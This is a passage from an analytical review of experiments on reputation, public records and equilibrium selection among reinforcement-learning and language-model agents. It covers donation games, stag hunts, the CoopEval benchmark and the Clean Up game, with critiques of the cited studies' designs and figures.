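At b = 5, any weight above 20% makes helping pay immediately, at least when the partner has the same label as the agent. The remedy thus works largely by removing the dilemma, and its success is weak evidence about what a reputation can do for agents that care only about their own payoffs. Cooperation reached 75% at most, because some agents adopted the usual reading of the labels and others the reversed one. Combining introspection with only 5% seeds brought it to at least 90%. (The best weight is hard to read off, since the paper's formula and its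 discussion use the same symbol in opposite senses.)

Without a central observer, a randomly chosen third agent judged each encounter. Judges earned nothing for judging well, and the group went back to defecting. Even with half of the agents seeded, the learners cooperated only 30% of the time. Adding introspection raised this to 80%, and in about three quarters of cases the agents settled on image scoring, which means judging an agent only by its last action.

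### Where simpler help was enough

Other experiments have had more success without seeds. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) used a game in which two players each have four coins and decide whether to put them into a pot. The pot is multiplied by a factor f, and the players share it equally. At f = 1.5, Q-learning agents defected when they had no reputations but cooperated steadily under stern judging.

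Orzan and colleagues suggest that the difference from the earlier result comes from the smaller gap between the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection. But contributing at f = 1.5 costs a player 1 coin and gives its partner 3, so b/c is 3, which should make cooperation harder than at the ratio of 5 where the earlier agents failed. The way agents were matched seems a more likely cause. Two agents played 200 rounds in a row, so a partner's label mostly showed how it had just treated the same agent. In effect, they were a fixed pair with a one-round memory. The agents also explored less, acting at random 1% of the time instead of 10%.

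The same study shows that noise in the payoffs weakens the effect of reputation. Deep Q-learning agents replace the table with a neural network. When these agents saw f only with a large random error, cooperation at f = 1.5 fell from 78% to 16%, and reputations raised it only to 33%. Seeds raised cooperation further, but they also raised it at f = 0.5, where both players lose by contributing. In that case, a group with 90% seeds contributed 45% of the time.

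*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) reports that learners can move from constant defection to helping good partners if δq > c/b, where q is the chance of seeing a partner's reputation. This matches the condition above for a group in which everyone already responds to labels, where h₁ − h₀ = q. In the version with image scoring, the agents always refuse bad partners and only have to learn how to treat good ones. Even their random help goes to agents with good labels, so a good label is beneficial from the start. In the paper's simulations, agents that start as defectors can also reach each of the leading eight strategies.

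Reputation can also affect how agents learn. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), agents with a low reputation rely mainly on their own experience, while those with a high reputation give more weight to information from their neighbours. The paper attributes the resulting cooperation to this change in learning, not to any direct reward for cooperating.

### A public record of punishments

A group can also record who punished whom. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) found that letting learning agents punish their own partners (direct punishment) raised cooperation, especially when combined with reputations and a choice of partner. Punishment by third parties raised cooperation even more, but groups that used only direct punishment earned significantly more, because punishing reduces the rewards of both the punisher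 and the punished.

Punishment can support a norm only if agents agree on what deserves it. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents learn this from a public record. They play games in which an agent can "zap" another nearby. The first zap briefly freezes the target, and a second one soon afterwards takes away 10 of its points. Whenever an agent could have zapped another, the record includes what that agent saw and whether it zapped.

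Each agent trains a classifier on this record to predict whether the group would punish what the agent currently sees. The agent then gets a small extra reward for zapping when the classifier predicts punishment, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it does not. This scheme builds in the motive to punish with the group, so agents learn only what to punish.

In one of the two games, agents plant red, green or blue berries, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Half the agents get double the reward from red berries and the other half from green. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, so each gains by leaving it to others. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey after eating, which gives the other agents a short visible record of its work. In the other game, agents have to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean.

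Agents with the classifier coordinated better and earned more in both games because they aimed their punishment better. They zapped one another at least as often as ordinary learners did. But the classifier also amplified whatever pattern appeared first, so the public record helped groups settle on an equilibrium but did not steer them to a good one. For example, if agents planted blue berries early on and punished those that did not plant, the group could settle on blue even though it was no agent's favourite colour.

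Vinitsky and colleagues tested the effect of making the record public in the pollution game. Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with the full record, probably because they had far fewer examples to learn from. The norm also depended on the programmers freezing the classifiers partway through training. When the classifiers kept learning, group earnings rose early and then collapsed, perhaps because agents forget how to recognise an offence that no longer occurs.

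### Rewards that depend on reputation

In LR2 ("Learning with Reputation Reward"), agents learn how to judge others from how their judgements affect their own payoffs, whereas the punishing agents learned a norm from the group's behaviour. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) placed 400 LR2 agents on a grid, where each played with its four neighbours. Each agent has one network that chooses actions and another that scores its neighbours between 0 and 1. An agent's reputation is a running average of the scores it receives.

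Training alternates between the action networks and the scoring networks. After the action networks update, the agents play again, and the scoring networks update according to how the neighbours' changed behaviour affected the scorer's payoffs. The scorer also receives a penalty for disagreeing with others about the same agent. A moderate penalty worked best, while a heavy one could reduce cooperation.

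An LR2 agent learns from a reward equal to its game payoff r × [β + (1 − β) × reputation], where β is a fixed weight. With β at 0.5, an agent with a reputation of 0.1 that gains 1.37 points by exploiting a cooperator receives a reward of about 0.75. An agent with a reputation of 0.75 that gains 1 point from mutual cooperation receives 0.875. Good judgements can thus make cooperation more rewarding than cheating, but only because the formula gives payoffs less weight when an agent's reputation is low.

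A comparison with agents that see reputations but learn from their ordinary payoffs shows how much of the effect is due to this. The baseline agents see only what their neighbours did before. All games pay 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection:

| Game (payoff for defecting on a cooperator, payoff for cooperating alone) | Past actions only | Reputation as information | LR2 |
|---|---|---|---|
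| Prisoner's dilemma (1.1, −0.1) | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma (1.3, −0.3) | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Stag hunt (0.9, −0.1) | 10% | 98% | 100% |
| Stag hunt (0.7, −0.3) | 28% | 99% | 100% |

The middle column is most relevant to whether a record helps agents cooperate. In the stag hunts, where an agent gains by cooperating if more than half of its neighbours do, learned reputations moved nearly the whole group to the better equilibrium. They did the same in the mild prisoner's dilemma but failed completely in the harsher one. Since every agent keeps the same four neighbours, these results also provide little evidence about cooperation between strangers.

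### How COOPER learns to judge

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, removed the link between reputation and reward. Their method, COOPER, trains the judging and the acting together from game payoffs alone. Each agent keeps a private score between −1 and 1 for every other agent, starting at 0, and shares its scores with its neighbours in a fixed social network. The game itself pairs agents at random. In each round:

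- The gossip module combines the agent's scores with those of its neighbours.
- The policy chooses an action, given the partner's updated score and an estimate of the agent's own reputation.
- The interaction module takes the partner's score and the pair's last two encounters, and produces a new score for the partner.
- The neighbours see the new score in the next round.

During training, the order changes: the program runs the gossip module, then the interaction module, then the policy, so the policy uses scores that already include the latest encounter. If an action turns out better than expected, the program adjusts the policy to make that action more likely and carries the adjustment back through the interaction and gossip modules, so all three learn from the same payoffs. Without the reordering, the score produced after an encounter would not affect the policy's choice, and the payoff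 from that choice could not train the module that produced the score.

Most experiments used ten agents and a donation game with b = 0.5 and c = 0.3. In one test, a single COOPER agent learned among agents that refuse to help anyone whose score is 0.5 or lower. These agents raise a partner's score by 0.25 when it helps them, so without gossip the COOPER agent would have to help each of them three times, giving up 0.9, before getting any help back. Any two agents meet only five or six times in an episode, and each round of mutual help is worth 0.2, so it would not recover the 0.9. With gossip, each act of help also raises its score with other agents. The COOPER agent learned to cooperate, and the others helped it in return. Because it then rated them more highly, they began to help one another as well. It earned more than agents trained with four other methods, including LR2 and ordinary policy-gradient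 learning.

When all ten agents used COOPER, cooperation reached about 73% in a network with a few highly connected members. Ordinary learners ended up defecting. LR2 also did worse than COOPER, even in a milder game with c = 0.1 that Song and colleagues chose because LR2 struggled in harsher ones. They attribute this to LR2's formula, which scales losses as well as gains, so being exploited hurts an agent with a good reputation more than one with a bad reputation. The criticism is fair, but they tested LR2 with random partners, while its designers built it for fixed neighbours.

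With the same amount of training, cooperation under COOPER fell to about 40% among 30 agents and 34% among 60. It also depended on the agents' starting scores. The 73% came from starting every score at 0, while in the same game starting them all at −1 gave 56% and starting them all at 1 gave 38%. Cooperation declined without the gossip module and never emerged without the interaction module. The second result is hard to interpret because, without the interaction module, agents do not score their own encounters and so have nothing to gossip about.

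### Tracing a reputation's later effects

COOPER still has to estimate from sampled payoffs whether an action was worth it. The "reciprocity gradient" of Lin and colleagues calculates the later effects of an action instead. In their donation game, a donor chooses how much to give, between nothing and a full donation, and the recipient then publishes a signal about the donor. The donor's signals make up its reputation. To find out what a little more generosity is worth, the method multiplies the links between an action and its eventual reward:

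- how much the recipient's signal changes with the donation
- how much the donor's reputation changes with the signal
- how much more later donors give to an agent with that reputation
- what their help is worth

Suppose c = 1 and b = 5, the signal rises one for one with the donation, and each signal makes up a tenth of the reputation. A full donation then raises the donor's reputation by 0.1 compared with giving nothing. If later donors give 0.1 more as a result, each adds 0.5 to the original donor's payoff, so two of them offset the 1 it gave up. The actual calculation also includes longer chains of effects, in which the donation changes other agents' reputations before its effects return to the donor.

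The learner cannot see how other agents decide, so it trains a model of each one on public observations. It then freezes these models, uses them to simulate the population, and replays recorded matchings. It adjusts its behaviour by tracing the effects backwards through the whole episode, then repeats the cycle with fresh observations. It learns which signals to publish about others in the same way.

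Lin and colleagues tested a single learner in populations with fixed behaviour. In one, it faced a constant defector and an agent whose generosity rose with both its own reputation and its partner's. The method reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation, while LR2 and a standard method without such models ended up giving almost nothing. When each agent could be another's donor only once, so that reputation was the only channel, the figure fell to 79% and the learner began to send the same signal about everybody. Part of its success had therefore come from meeting the same partners again, which may also have helped the agents that played 200 rounds in a row.

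The method solves the problem of delay, but it doesn't help at the start of training if no agent responds to reputations yet. The third link is then zero, so the whole product is zero, and the learner correctly learns to give nothing.

### Scores that only one group understands

Song and colleagues report that COOPER agents that learned together in a fully connected network converged on a strange rule. An agent helps a partner whose score is above −0.3 and refuses one whose score is below −0.6. It lowers the partner's score by about 1 after helping and raises it by about 1 after refusing. The score therefore records whether the partner has just received help, not how the partner behaved. Two agents that start at 0 alternate between helping each other in one round and refusing each other in the next.

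Song and colleagues describe this as an equilibrium. Their argument considers an agent B that refuses once and then returns to the rule. These are B's payoffs when its partner A follows the rule throughout:

| | First round | Second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B follows the rule | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B refuses once, then follows the rule | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| B always refuses | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

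A's next move depends only on A's last move, so A helps in every other round whatever B does. A single refusal gains B nothing, but constant refusal more than doubles B's payoff, so the rule as printed gives B no reason to cooperate. The trained networks' choices also depend on gossip and the agent's own reputation, so they may respond to cheating in ways this summary of the rule leaves out.

A rising score could have meant the opposite, since nothing in the game determines which direction is good. Song and colleagues note that one agent may regard a score of 0.7 as favourable while another does not. This is harmless within one training run if the agents' scoring and actions have adapted to each other, but it becomes a problem when an agent from elsewhere reads the score. An agent used to the conventional meaning would take a low score as a warning, when it may only mean that somebody recently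 helped the agent with that score.

The obvious test is to train two groups separately and then mix them, but Song and colleagues do not report doing this. In their closest experiments, a COOPER agent joins agents that follow a fixed rule, but it trains among them and so has time to learn their convention.

Two groups that read stern judging's labels in opposite ways can each cooperate fully on their own but refuse to help each other after a merger. Suppose everyone in one group of ten helps partners labelled 1 and refuses those labelled 0, while everyone in another group of ten does the reverse. After the merger, members of the first group keep the label 1 and members of the second keep the label 0. Each agent helps the nine others from its old group and refuses the ten newcomers, so cooperation falls from 100% to 47%. Each group treats the other as defectors even though the record is accurate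 and everyone is judged by the same rule. Simple standing and image scoring avoid this particular split because, under either rule, helping always earns the same label.

Seeded agents could settle which label is the good one if both groups kept learning. A learner using the reciprocity gradient might also discover this by observing which label gets agents help, since Lin and colleagues do not tell it what a high signal means. But they tested only a single such learner joining an unchanging population, whereas two merged groups of learners would be adapting to each other.

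## Language-model agents choosing between equilibria, 2025 and 2026

In a stag hunt, an agent has nothing to gain by cheating a partner who cooperates, so a record of past play can help only by changing what agents expect of one another. Since 2025, researchers have tested language-model agents that share a history and have to align their choices. The agents often reached the better equilibrium, but in most of these experiments something other than the record could explain this.

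### Five players, three stag hunters needed

In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents play a stag hunt for up to four rounds. They tested seven models, and all the agents in a group ran on the same model. Their main results come from groups of five in which the hunt succeeds if at least three agents choose stag. An agent that chooses stag gets 4 if the hunt succeeds and 0 if it fails, while an agent that chooses hare gets 2 either way.

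Suppose an agent expects each of the other four to choose stag with probability q, independently of one another:

- choosing hare earns 2
- choosing stag earns 4 if at least two of the other four also choose it, and 0 otherwise
- so stag pays if the chance of at least two others is 1/2 or more
- the chance of fewer than two is (1 − q)⁴ + 4q(1 − q)³ = (1 − q)³(1 + 3q)
- this is 1/2 or less when q is at least 0.386

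Stag is therefore the better choice if the agent expects each of the others to choose it with a probability of about 0.39 or more. An agent with no idea what the others will do easily meets this condition. If it assigns each of them a 50% chance of choosing stag, it has a 69% chance of a successful hunt and an expected payoff of 2.75 from stag. Liu and colleagues describe universal hare hunting as the risk-dominant equilibrium, but by this fifty-fifty test it is not risk-dominant in this version of the game. If the hunt needed all five agents, the cutoff would be 0.84.

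The order of play makes the better outcome even easier to reach. The agents choose in turn, and each sees the earlier choices in that round. If two agents have chosen stag, the fifth gains by joining them. The fourth can therefore choose stag if even one agent has already done so, because the fifth will follow. The third can choose stag whatever the first two did, because the fourth and fifth will both follow. Agents that reason this way all hunt stag in the first round, without any record of earlier rounds. Universal hare hunting is still an equilibrium, but it relies on later agents refusing to join a stag hunt even when they would gain by joining.

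The prompt also instructs each agent to "help the group coordinate on the best equilibrium". An agent that follows this instruction has much less to decide than one told only to maximise its own points. High success in this experiment is therefore weak evidence that agents would find the better equilibrium without that instruction.

### What happened when a program inverted the choices

Liu and colleagues tested how well coordination survives unreliable reports. At the start of each game, a program picked some agents at random and inverted all their choices. If one of these agents chose stag, the program entered hare in the public transcript, carried out hare, and had the same model write a one-sentence justification for hare. The other agents saw only the altered entry and did not know how many agents the program had picked, or which ones.

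The researchers then calculated success in two ways, from the original choices and from the actions that the program carried out:

| Share of agents inverted | Success by original choices | Success by executed actions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | 97% |
| 80% | 78% | 12% |

The gap at 80% follows mostly from the rules of the game. When all five agents choose stag and the program inverts four of those choices, it carries out one stag and four hares. The hunt can then succeed only if at least two of the inverted agents choose hare, which they have no reason to do. If everyone chooses stag, the hunt succeeds with up to two inversions.

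The inversion changed the agents' actions as well as the record, so this isn't a clean experiment on a false record. The transcript misrepresented what the agents had wanted to do, but it accurately showed the actions that determined everyone's payoff, and each hare choice counted against the hunt. An agent that became more cautious after seeing many hare choices was responding correctly to what the group was doing.

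By this standard, the agents whose choices the program did not invert were not cautious enough. They could have earned 2 in every round by always choosing hare, but they averaged 1.70 when the program inverted the choices of 60% of the group and 1.44 when it inverted those of 80%.

To isolate the effect of a false record, the program would have to alter the transcript but carry out the original choices. Liu and colleagues leave that for future work. (Agents that falsify reports deliberately, in systems open to outsiders, raise further problems.)

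The experiment also had no matched honest groups of three or five, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 97% to 78% came from the altered transcripts. The 78% doesn't indicate how groups of five would have done without inversion, because the agents had been reading altered entries when they made those choices. Only pairs played without any inversion. In those games, five of the seven models earned the maximum of 4, and the other two averaged about 3.6.

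The agents appear to have used the transcript, though the evidence is limited. An agent that had seen only stag choices was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag than one that had seen only hare choices. This is a correlation, and an agent's own earlier choices may have influenced the transcript it read. The comparison using inverted choices is more informative. When the program inverted the displayed choices of 60% or 80% of the group, a cutoff rule predicted agents' choices better from the visible history than from the hidden original choices. At 20% and 40%, the rule predicted better from the hidden choices, perhaps because agents were willing to overlook a few hares.

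Liu and colleagues also tested three versions of the cutoff rule, which matched 83% to 85% of the agents' choices. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8b, followed the rules only about 62% of the time. These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline, because a rule that always predicted stag would also score well for agents that usually chose stag.

### Records and repetition in CoopEval

The CoopEval benchmark gives agents less help. Tewolde and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own points, and they gave the actions neutral labels so that a model could not simply recall what it had read about the game. They included a two-player stag hunt as a check on their main experiments, and tested six models in every combination. When both players hunt stag, each gets 5. Average payoffs were:

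| Condition | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| One round | 3.67 |
| Repeated, same partner | 4.79 |
| Repeated, new partners, with a first-order record | 4.96 |
| Repeated, new partners, with a higher-order record | 4.89 |

After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8, and the records covered the last three rounds. Agents with either kind of record came close to the maximum, and the difference between the two kinds was within the margin of error. The models that had done worst in a single round gained the most. With a first-order record, GPT-4o rose from 3.25 to 5.00 and GPT-5.2 from 3.42 to 5.00.

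Records were therefore at least as good as a fixed partner in the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gets 1 if everyone defects and 2 if everyone cooperates, the same models averaged 1.77 with a fixed partner but only 1.41 with a first-order record. This fits the difference in incentives between the games. An agent that reads that its partner usually hunts stag has good reason to hunt stag too, but in the prisoner's dilemma an agent can also use a record of cooperation to find a partner to exploit.

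However, the stag hunt results do not show that reading the records caused the improvement, because the condition without records lasted one round, while both conditions with records were repeated. The published averages can be used to check how much the records could have contributed. Tewolde and colleagues ran 15 rounds and weighted each one 0.8 times as much as the one before, so the first round, when no agent had a past to look up, carries about 21% of the weight in the average.

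- the average with first-order records fell short of 5 by 0.04
- if the whole shortfall arose in the first round, that round fell short by 0.04/0.21, or about 0.19
- so the agents averaged at least 4.8 in the first round

This is far above the 3.67 they averaged with only one round, so most of the improvement came before the agents had anything to read. They may have hunted stag because they expected more rounds, or because they expected later partners to see what they did. CoopEval can't separate these explanations because it has no condition in which agents meet new partners every round and have no records.

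### Adding one word to a full history

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) used a harsher four-player stag hunt. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10. If anyone hunts hare, the stag hunters get 0 and the hare hunters get 3. If each of the other three players independently hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag earns 10q³ on average, which is at least 3 when q is about 0.67 or more. When q is 0.5, stag earns 1.25 on average, less than half the payoff from hare.

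Every agent saw everything that the others had done in earlier rounds. In half of the conditions, each agent also broadcast a single word before the group chose. The word could be anything, and it committed nobody to anything. Cooperation rates were:

| Group | History only | History and one word |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs, each from one model family | 52.2% | 100% |

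Every group played with a history, so this comparison measures the effect of adding messages to a history but not the effect of the history itself. The mixed groups had a complete and accurate public record and still did not cooperate, so such a record is not always enough for cooperation.

The history had little chance to affect the agents' choices, because the games lasted three rounds and the agents had no history to read in the first. A longer game might not have helped the mixed groups much, though. Once everyone has hunted hare, the agents have no reason to expect a change based on the record. The large groups of people in Van Huyck's experiment got stuck in a similar way.

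A message can change what agents expect in the next round, even if earlier rounds went badly. In rounds where agents cooperated, 73% of the messages were the word "stag". As noted earlier, a promise to hunt stag is fairly believable. Words that did not name an action, such as "together", worked less well.

The result for the pairs suggests that similar training also has an influence, since two models from the same family may choose alike without any shared past. This could also have helped the groups in the five-player experiment, which all ran on a single model. When Liu and colleagues mixed models within a group, success did not change significantly, but they had few matched runs. Their transcript also included each agent's confidence and a sentence of justification, so it carried messages as well as a record of actions.

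Madmoun and Lahlou report the same pattern for OpenAI models including GPT-4o and o1-preview, whose cooperation rose from 0% to 100% with messages. They tested these models in a public goods game with punishment, in which players decide how much to pay into a common pot, so the result does not show whether the models need messages in a stag hunt.

### Fifty agents forecasting a crowd

In a larger group, an agent may need to predict only how many others will take part. *When Machines Meet Each Other* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation with 50 GPT-5 agents. Each agent had a private value for taking part, from 0 to 49. An agent that took part received this value plus β for every other participant, and paid a price p. Before deciding, each agent forecast how many agents would take part.

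Network effects of this kind can produce several equilibria, as when everybody joins a platform because everybody else has, or nobody joins because it is empty. Whether they do so here depends on β. If n agents take part, they will be the n with the highest values, so the least keen of them has a value of 50 − n. Counting that agent among the participants, as the published equilibrium prices do:

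- it is willing to take part if 50 − n + βn ≥ p
- this is the same as 50 − (1 − β)n ≥ p
- when β is below 1, the left side falls steadily as n rises, so it crosses p only once

Liu and colleagues set β at 0.25 or 0.75, so each of their games has only one equilibrium. Each extra participant raises everyone else's payoff by at most 0.75, but each successive agent values taking part 1 less than the agent before. With β at 1.5 and a price of 60, full participation and no participation would both be equilibria. The experiment therefore tests whether agents can align their expectations with a single equilibrium, not which of several they select.

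Without any history, the agents' forecasts were too low when the price was low and too high when it was high. The typical error (the root-mean-square gap between a forecast and equilibrium turnout) was 6.7 participants at β = 0.25 and 14.0 at β = 0.75. The researchers then let the agents see earlier prices and turnouts, while the price either moved steadily or swung up and down:

| Price path | β = 0.25, shortest history | β = 0.25, longest history | β = 0.75, shortest history | β = 0.75, longest history |
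|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily rising | 6.2 | 2.2 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| Steadily falling | 9.0 | 2.5 | 17.2 | 5.0 |
| Shrinking swings | 15.9 | 6.5 | 18.7 | 13.9 |
| Growing swings | 17.2 | 4.3 | 18.7 | 9.1 |

(The shortest history was one round. The paper gives the longest as six rounds in one place and 13 in another.)

Long steady histories cut the error by more than 60% compared with no history. With shrinking swings, even the longest history left the error about the same as with no history. With growing swings, the longest history reduced the error by about a third, so Liu and colleagues' conclusion that irregular histories do little for coordination is too strong for that case. A single round of irregular history was worse than none, and at β = 0.25 it more than doubled the error.

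The agents may have relied too heavily on the last turnout they saw. At β = 0.75, the equilibrium turnouts along the path with shrinking swings are 0, 50, 10, 40, 20 and 30. An agent that simply repeated the previous turnout would be wrong by 50, then 40, 30, 20 and 10. On a steady path, where turnout changes by 10 each round, it would be wrong by 10 every time. The agents did better than this on the irregular path, so they must have paid some attention to the price. But the comparison shows how an accurate record can mislead agents when conditions have since changed.

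The error also measures distance from the theoretical equilibrium, not from the number of agents that actually took part, so a larger error does not always mean a worse forecast. If the other 49 agents misjudge the turnout, a good forecaster should expect their mistakes and may therefore end up further from the equilibrium.

### Conventions without a public record

Groups can also settle on a shared choice when no member sees what the whole group has done. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents play a naming game. Two randomly drawn agents each chose a name from the same list, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they did not. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters and did not know that it belonged to a larger group, but the groups still converged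 on a single name.

A simplified version, in which each agent uses the name that most of its last five partners used, shows how this can happen. If 60% of a large group use one of two names, that name will be in the majority in 68% of memories. After the agents act on those memories and form new ones, the share rises to 81%, and after another round to 95%. Private samples are enough because they turn a small majority into a larger one.

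The same memories would have the opposite effect in Skyrms's stag hunt, where hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner is more than 75% likely to do the same. An agent with five memories would hunt stag only if it remembered meeting at least four stag hunters. If 60% of the group hunted stag, only 34% of agents would remember that many, and in the next cycle only 5% would. The group would converge on hare just as reliably.

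The naming game avoids this problem because all its equilibria have equal payoffs and none is riskier than another. It shows that language-model agents can form a convention from private experience, but not that they would form a good one. Ashery and colleagues found that some names won more often than others even when individual agents had no initial preference between them. They also found that a committed minority that always used a different name could overturn an established convention if it was large enough. A group's convention can therefore depend on how its members interact or on a committed minority, and agents without a public record cannot easily detect either influence.

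### The missing comparison

None of these five experiments compares how language-model agents play a coordination game with more than one equilibrium when they have a truthful public record and when they don't, so the experiments don't establish how much a record changes which equilibrium the agents reach.

Such an experiment could pair agents at random from a larger group, as Camera and Casari did with people. In one condition, an agent would see only its own encounters, and in the other it would also see what everyone else had done. Everything else should stay the same, including the number of rounds the agents expect, since CoopEval's agents seem to have changed their behaviour before they had any record to read. The agents would have to choose simultaneously and without messages, and their instructions should not tell them to aim for the best equilibrium.

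The result is likely to depend on the game's cutoff. Suppose half of the recorded choices were stag. Agents that expect the future to resemble the past should hunt stag in the five-player game, where the cutoff is 0.39, and hare in the four-player game, where it is 0.67. The same truthful record could therefore move one group to stag and keep the other hunting hare, so an experiment with only one cutoff could easily mislead.

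## Learned agents and human participants compared

Both people and trained agents have sometimes cooperated and sometimes failed to when they could see past behavior, but they have mostly played different games. A fair comparison would give both the same task and the same record of past behavior. One Google DeepMind study comes close to this for reinforcement-learning agents. Language models are harder to compare with people because researchers usually rely on human results from older experiments, sometimes from games that hardly resemble the ones the models played.

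### Apples and a polluted river

Clean Up is a simple video game in which five players pick apples in an orchard. As pollution builds up in a nearby river, the apples grow more slowly, and above a certain level they stop growing. Players can clean the river for everyone's benefit, but they have to leave the orchard to do it. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) had people and agents play this game with and without a visible record. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) revised the study in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*.

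The 120 human participants formed 24 groups of five. Each group played seven two-minute episodes in each of two conditions. In the named condition, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other four players looked alike, and participants saw only their own bar. The researchers also trained 120 agents for each condition and sorted them into groups of five.

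Both people and agents cleaned significantly more in the named condition than in the anonymous one, and their groups earned more. They also took turns at the river more often. The areas that different players cleaned overlapped more in the named condition, which suggests that players were not dividing the river into territories instead.

The published test statistics give a rough idea of how strongly people and agents responded. Setting aside differences between groups, the condition accounted for these shares of the remaining variation:

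| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of cleaning | 39% | 78% |
| Group earnings | 22% | 87% |
| Turn-taking | 9% | 71% |
| Division into territories | 31% | 58% |

The agents responded in the same direction as people but much more consistently. The amounts are not comparable because the researchers used different settings for the two versions. For example, apples grew back about twice as fast for people.

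The human result has two possible explanations besides reputation. The named condition added identities and a record of contributions together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. (In Camera and Casari's 2009 experiment, a record without identities had no measurable effect.) Players could also pay 4 points to fine somebody 40. They could aim these fines at free riders more easily when they could see who was cleaning, so people may have cleaned partly to avoid fines.

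### Who should do the cleaning?

Clean Up also differs from the games in earlier sections. McKee and colleagues classed a participant as cooperating in an episode if they spent at least 76 steps cleaning, out of 2,000. Participants collected this many apples on average:

| | All four others cooperate | All four others defect |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 372 | 150 |
| Player defects | 466 | 110 |

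When everybody else cleans, a player gains 94 apples by free riding, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But when nobody else cleans, a player gains 40 by cleaning alone. If these averages reflect the effect of cleaning, and not just differences in skill between players, everyone free riding isn't an equilibrium. Game theorists use the name "chicken" for this kind of game, in which each player wants the work done but would rather leave it to someone else.

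A record is therefore useful here mainly for showing who has done their share, and taking turns is a natural way to split the work. It isn't needed to reassure a lone cooperator, who is better off cleaning even if no one else does. So the study is better evidence that records help groups share a burden than that they help groups escape universal defection.

### How much of the match came from the design

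Most learning algorithms fail to cooperate in Clean Up. The researchers therefore gave every agent a second reward in addition to what it earned in the game:

- total reward = game reward + reputation term
- reputation term = −α × (shortfall below the group's average cleaning) − β × (excess above that average)

Each agent had its own α, between 2.4 and 3.0, and its own β, between 0.16 and 0.20, so it was penalized about 15 times as heavily for falling behind the group as for getting ahead of it. An agent's cleaning level rose by 1 each time it cleaned and fell by 3% every step, so it halved in about 23 steps if the agent stopped cleaning. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps.

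With α at 2.7 and β at 0.18, and an average that includes all five agents, the penalties work out as follows:

- If nobody cleans, every level is 0 and nobody pays a penalty.
- If one agent reaches a level of 1, the average is 0.2. That agent loses 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.14 per step, and each of the others loses 2.7 × 0.2 = 0.54.
- If four agents have a level of 1 and the fifth has 0, the average is 0.8. The fifth loses 2.7 × 0.8 = 2.2 per step, more than it would gain by eating two apples.

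The formula penalizes agents lightly for cleaning first and heavily for holding out once others have started, without rewarding cleaning itself. A reputation system is supposed to have roughly this effect, but here the programmers supplied the pressure, so the other agents didn't have to.

The effect of anonymity on the agents also follows largely from the design, because anonymity interferes with the input to the added reward. McKee and colleagues say the anonymous condition hid the cleaning of any agent more than nine squares away. An agent in the orchard could then miss much of the cleaning at the river, which would lower the average it compared itself with and shrink its penalty. Hughes and colleagues say the same condition added heavy noise to the contribution data, although both papers report identical test statistics for the agents.

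By the end of training, the penalties were small compared with what the agents earned from apples. Hughes and colleagues infer that the reputation term mainly helps agents discover cleaning while they learn. However, the penalties would also be small if they were an effective deterrent, because agents would avoid them. Removing the term after training would show whether the agents still needed it.

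Both conditions used agents with the reputation term, so the study cannot show how a record affects agents rewarded only for apples. Hughes and colleagues argue that most rival models would predict no effect of anonymity, because those models depend on how much others earn or clean, not on who the others are. They do not claim that theirs is the only model that would fit, or that reputation necessarily explains the human behaviour.

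The most informative similarity between the agents and the human participants is that both preferred taking turns to dividing the river into territories. The reputation term discourages a permanent split between cleaners and eaters, but agents could have satisfied it by cleaning separate stretches of river for equal amounts of time. Hughes and colleagues suggest that turns are easier to learn. When a cleaner returns to the orchard, apples soon become scarcer, which is a reliable cue for another agent to start cleaning. Agents that start by moving at random almost never stay in separate territories long enough to discover the benefits.

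### Language models beside human data

Three studies compare how language models play repeated games with human results that others had already published. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026), a small study from a high school, tested five small open models. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft, tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5.

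| | Game | Human data | What the models saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and Raffo | Prisoner's dilemma, 100 rounds | Same payoffs and length | Past rounds with a fixed partner |
| Teo | Public goods game for four, 10 rounds | Same rules | Others' contributions, without names |
| Fontana and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma, 100 rounds against a random program | Different games and opponents | Last ten rounds with the same opponent |

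None of the three studies gave people and models the same public record of named partners. They can show how models differ from people in habits that a record would affect, such as trust and retaliation, but not how a record would change those habits.

### Cooperation before there is any history

The three models that Fontana and colleagues tested rarely defected first. People are less trusting on average. In the experiments described earlier, 43% to 87% of participants cooperated in the first round, depending on the game and what they could see.

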